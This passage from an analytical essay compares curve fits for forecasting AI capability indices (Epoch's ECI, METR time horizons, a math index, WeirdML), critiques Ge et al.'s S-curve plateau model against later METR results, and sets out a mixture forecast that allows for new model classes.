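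Fifteen months later, the quadratic did best. Fitted to all eighteen records, it had forecast 173.7 for Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 in November 2026. But the same curve was 1.8 points too high for Claude Fable 5 in June, which makes this success less impressive. The ranking of the curves depends on the cut-off, so the method averages over many cut-offs.

### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

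In April 2026, Epoch AI used this method on four measures of ability. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The other two were indices that Epoch built with a two-parameter item response model. One was a mathematics index that combined question-by-question results from MATH level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and the contest collection MathArena. The other was based on WeirdML, the machine-learning programming test.

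Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, with t counting years from the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + b·t | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for each class | Constant within a class, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with one breakpoint | Changes at most once |
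| Log-augmented linear | a + t·(b + c·ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(c·t) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

The time-horizon scale is already logarithmic, so a straight line means a constant doubling time, while the exponential curve means the doubling time shrinks.

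Epoch measured errors for the next release and for all releases within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose in advance to use the six-month window as the main test, as a compromise between looking far enough ahead and having enough data. The earliest cut-offs were January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch calculated the errors per release and per day so that months with many releases wouldn't dominate the result.

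Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the lowest errors across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The result held in all four of Epoch's ways of preparing the data. But several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

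The evidence for acceleration is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one shape. A single straight line did worse on all three measures, but a jump and a smooth curve performed so similarly that which one did better could depend on the measure.

### No acceleration on WeirdML

On WeirdML, the single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests this is because models get only five attempts and no external tools. If so, the speed-up should reappear when models attempt the same tasks with more tries and with tools.

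The other explanation is that WeirdML has few results from before reasoning models, which would have made a moderate change hard to detect. The failure to find acceleration on WeirdML is therefore not strong evidence that the pace stayed the same.

The three measures that did show faster progress rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both fields, and a computer can check most answers in them. Epoch warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a general acceleration than agreement among three unrelated measures would be.

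### Limits of the comparison

Epoch tested the stability of its rankings by dropping one observation at a time, or one continuous 10% block of the daily data. It counted a curve among the best if that curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. With twenty or fewer observations, a single trial is at least 5% of the total, so dropping one model can be enough for a curve to qualify. Qualifying is therefore weak evidence for a curve, though it would be strong evidence if no other curve qualified.

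Epoch describes this check as approximate and not a formal statistical test. Dropping one model can't show whether a result depends on a group, such as the first few reasoning models. The forecast windows also overlap, so one unusual model affects the errors at several cut-offs. The time horizon data were even more limited, because Epoch used version 1.1 of METR's measurements, for which METR (2026) had re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the earlier version.

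Even an expanding window uses some information from the future. Epoch estimates all ECI scores together, so a model's score in an early window partly reflects benchmarks and models that came later. The class split depends even more on hindsight, because a forecaster in June 2024 had no reasoning models to fit and no reason to choose September as the dividing date. Cross-validation can test whether two lines predict well once both classes exist, but not whether anyone could have predicted the jump.

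### A model with two S-curves

The eight curves either keep a constant pace or speed up, except for a piecewise line that happens to bend downwards. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that time horizons may instead level off. In their account, the scaling of ordinary models drove early growth and then slowed, and reasoning kept the total rising. Their equation multiplies the two:

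h = γ₁ · B(d) · (1 + γ₂ · R(d))

Here h is the time horizon of a model released on date d. B is base ability, and R is reasoning ability, which is zero for a model that doesn't use reasoning. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. In the main version, B and R both follow S-curves:

B(d) = σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

R(d) = σ(θ₁·d + θ₂)

An S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Its turning point is halfway up, where growth in absolute terms starts to slow.

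Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that resembles the usual split between classes. The term log B is the old class's trend, and log(1 + γ₂·R) is the reasoning models' lead. That lead when reasoning models first appear is the level shift, and its later growth is the slope change. Unlike in the usual split, both trends flatten with time.

Ge and colleagues also prove that the product of several equally steep S-curves grows exponentially until the first curve reaches its turning point. Each curve stops adding to the growth rate once it passes its turning point, and the product levels off after the last one does. If new technologies keep arriving, new S-curves replace the finished ones and growth can look exponential for a long time. On this view, extending METR's trend means predicting that breakthroughs will continue.

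They fitted the equation to 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art. In the fit, base ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning ability was projected to reach its own on 6 June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattens while the exponential keeps rising.

| Fit | Mean squared error | Typical error in minutes |
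|---|---|---|
| One S-curve | 27.37 | 5 |
| Base times reasoning, S-curves | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 |
| Base times reasoning, flexible curves | 511.80 | 23 |
| Base times reasoning, exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 |

These errors are a poor way to choose between the fits. Ge and colleagues measured them on the same models they used for fitting, and their equation has six parameters for the trend while METR's has two. METR also fitted its curve to logarithms, but the table reports every curve's error in raw minutes, which depends almost entirely on the newest models. An estimate thirty times too high for GPT-2's two-second horizon is off by about one minute, while an estimate 10% off for GPT-5 is off by about fourteen.

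The turning points are also extrapolations. The last non-reasoning model on the list is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month before the estimated turning point in base ability. The last reasoning model is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, more than six months before the estimated turning point in reasoning.

METR gives a more general reason for rejecting S-curves. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

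Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They say the comparison of errors is unfair, the multiplication is an unproven assumption, and they left out influences such as data and model design. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible and offer their forecast as an alternative rather than a rebuttal.

### Time horizons after the forecasts part

The single S-curve fitted best but was the first to fail on later models. Its turning point was 6 June 2025, and an S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at that point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's estimates as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, from April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, from July. The curve was therefore at roughly 1 hour 40 minutes in June, which puts the ceiling at about 3 hours 20 minutes. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its measurements in December 2025, at almost five hours, two months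 before the preprint appeared, and added Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks after the preprint. After a correction in early March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and even the lower end of the 95% interval, 5.3 hours, was well above the ceiling.

The equation with two S-curves allows more growth but still limits it. When reasoning ability reaches its turning point, R is one half, so the factor 1 + γ₂·R can at most double from there. Base ability is already past its own turning point, so it can also grow by less than a factor of two. After 6 June 2026, the horizon can therefore rise less than fourfold, whatever the values of γ₁ and γ₂. If base ability has nearly levelled off by then, the limit is closer to twofold.

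The two forecasts still agree at that date, so the exponential gives the starting point. The long-run pace that Cotra used implied somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026, and therefore at most about 10 hours one doubling earlier, around June. That puts the equation's ceiling below 40 hours and probably nearer 20.

METR's November 2026 update favours continued growth. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, or roughly 40 hours. That is at or above the ceiling and about twice the long-run exponential's value for December. Epoch's 1 September data include OpenAI's releases up to July but not GPT-6 Astra, so the model probably came out after the two forecasts diverged.

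The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is weaker evidence on this point. The trend it describes includes many models from before July 2026, so the doubling time could stay short for a while even if growth had begun to slow. The level reached by the newest models is a more direct test.

But that level is uncertain because METR's new tasks are much longer than the old ones, and most of their human completion times are estimates. In a reanalysis of METR's horizons, ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the variation between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. A constant error would also shift the older models' horizons and the ceiling fitted to them, but an error confined to the new, longer tasks could make a real slowdown look like growth.

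The result also applies mainly to work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design AI evaluations and to score philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. But Faisal writes that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

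*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a large gap between METR-style extrapolations and company data on real work. Naam converted ECI scores into time horizons at an 80% success rate. The results were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolation from June to October 2026. The measures cover different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that the plateau forecast was right about METR's own tasks. It does suggest that forecasters should not apply METR's doubling time to ordinary research work without separate evidence.

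### The September 2026 line against Claude Fable 5.2

Epoch AI's line for reasoning models can be tested more cleanly, because Epoch fixed it in September, before the next scores came out. Its table predicts a score of 168.0 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.05. Bogaart and colleagues reported that month that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is 6 points above the line and about five months earlier than the line reaches that score.

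The reported score of 174 is too close to the edge of the interval to call inside or outside. A week earlier, the upper end of the interval was 173.7, and the score before rounding could be anything from 173.5 to 174.5. If the trend was right, about one record in twenty would land this high. An occasional extreme score is also less surprising because more than one record has appeared since June and forecasters pay most attention to scores that look unusual.

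But the models around it also scored high. The previous record was 169, which the trend line doesn't reach until December, so the model that set it was also above the trend. Hong lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, so Astra must have scored at least 169 too. Three high scores in a row are harder to explain as scatter than one. However, the scores aren't independent, because they come from two companies competing over a few months and share the same benchmarks.

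Part of the gap may come from changes in the index. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Epoch scored Claude Fable 5 at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. By September, their scores had risen about a point and a half, to 162.5 and 161.7, although neither model had changed. The November score comes from a later version of the scale than the September line. Another upward shift of that size would explain about a quarter of the 6-point gap, while a downward shift would mean that the true gap is larger than 6 points.

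The fair test is to refit the reasoning line using only models released by June 2026, with every score taken from the November version, and then extend the line to November. Until someone does that, the score suggests that the line may be too low, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a steeper slope, a new jump or a change of scale.

### Forecasting from the split

Once a new class of models is at the frontier, a short-range forecast needs only that class's current level and slope. The trend line for reasoning models rises about 14.2 points a year, so it goes from 162.0 in June 2026 to 176.1 in June 2027. The old trend, the original jump, and the choice of whether to keep GPT-4 in the old series don't affect this forecast. They matter for explaining past progress and estimating how large another jump might be.

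The prediction interval makes no allowance for the arrival of another class. A simple way to include that possibility is to assume that new classes arrive at an average rate of λ a year. If each one brings a jump Δ and raises the slope by g, the average addition over a period of H years is

λ·H·Δ + λ·g·H²/2

The first term is the expected number of new classes multiplied by the jump. The second term is smaller over short periods because a class that arrives partway through has, on average, only half the period to build up a lead. It grows with the square of H, so it becomes the larger term over longer periods.

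Epoch's frontier series contains one new model class in the 3.24 years from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, or 0.31 a year. The table is based on that rate and on the assumption that a future class would resemble the reasoning models.

| Counting from June 2026 | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning line alone | 176 | 204 |
| Chance of at least one new class | 27% | 60% |
| Average addition, with GPT-4 in the old series | 2.7 | 15 |
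| Average addition, without GPT-4 | 2.0 | 9 |

The average can mislead, because few outcomes are close to it. Over one year, the likeliest case by far is no new class and no addition. If a class does arrive halfway through, it adds about 7 to 9 points. A better forecast combines the two cases:

F(score) = (1 − P)·F₀(score) + P·F₁(score)

P is the chance of a new model class, F₀ is the distribution of scores without one, and F₁ is the distribution with one. Combining the two distributions leaves the central forecast almost unchanged but adds a long upper tail.

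The rate is little better than a guess, because one arrival in 3.24 years is compatible, at the 95% level, with anything from less than one per century to 1.7 per year. A forecaster should try several rates, especially beyond the first year, when the choice of rate can affect the forecast more than the uncertainty in the fitted slope does.

The same reasoning gives a rough probability that Fable 5.2 belongs to a new class. If new classes arrive at a rate of 0.31 a year, the chance that one had arrived between June and mid-November was about 12%. If we treat Epoch's interval as a bell curve, a score of 174 is nearly four times as likely after a jump of 4.7 points as without one, which raises the chance to about 35%. This calculation leaves out the changes in the index and the possibility of a steeper slope, both of which would lower the estimate.

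A forecaster also has to avoid counting future jumps twice. A long trend fitted across several model classes already includes jumps at their past rate, as Ge and colleagues point out about METR's exponential, so adding an allowance for future jumps would make the forecast too high. That allowance should be added only to a line fitted within one class, such as Epoch's line for reasoning models.

The slope can change even within one model class. If the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic lasts and spreads to other companies, a line fitted mostly to earlier models will be too low for later ones. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning needs rapidly growing amounts of compute suggests a slower pace instead.

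Deciding what counts as a new class is easier before the scores arrive. dprkay suspects a substantial jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, which include Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 scored almost 5 points higher on the ECI than Claude Opus 4.8, which was released twelve days earlier. That gap is about the size of the original reasoning jump. But Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro's overall record by only 0.8 points and was only 0.5 points above the reasoning line. Because Anthropic had been behind the frontier, its large gain advanced the field by an ordinary amount. A forecaster who writes down the defining change in advance, such as a new training method, and then compares models with and without it is less likely to mistake one company's catching up for a new class.
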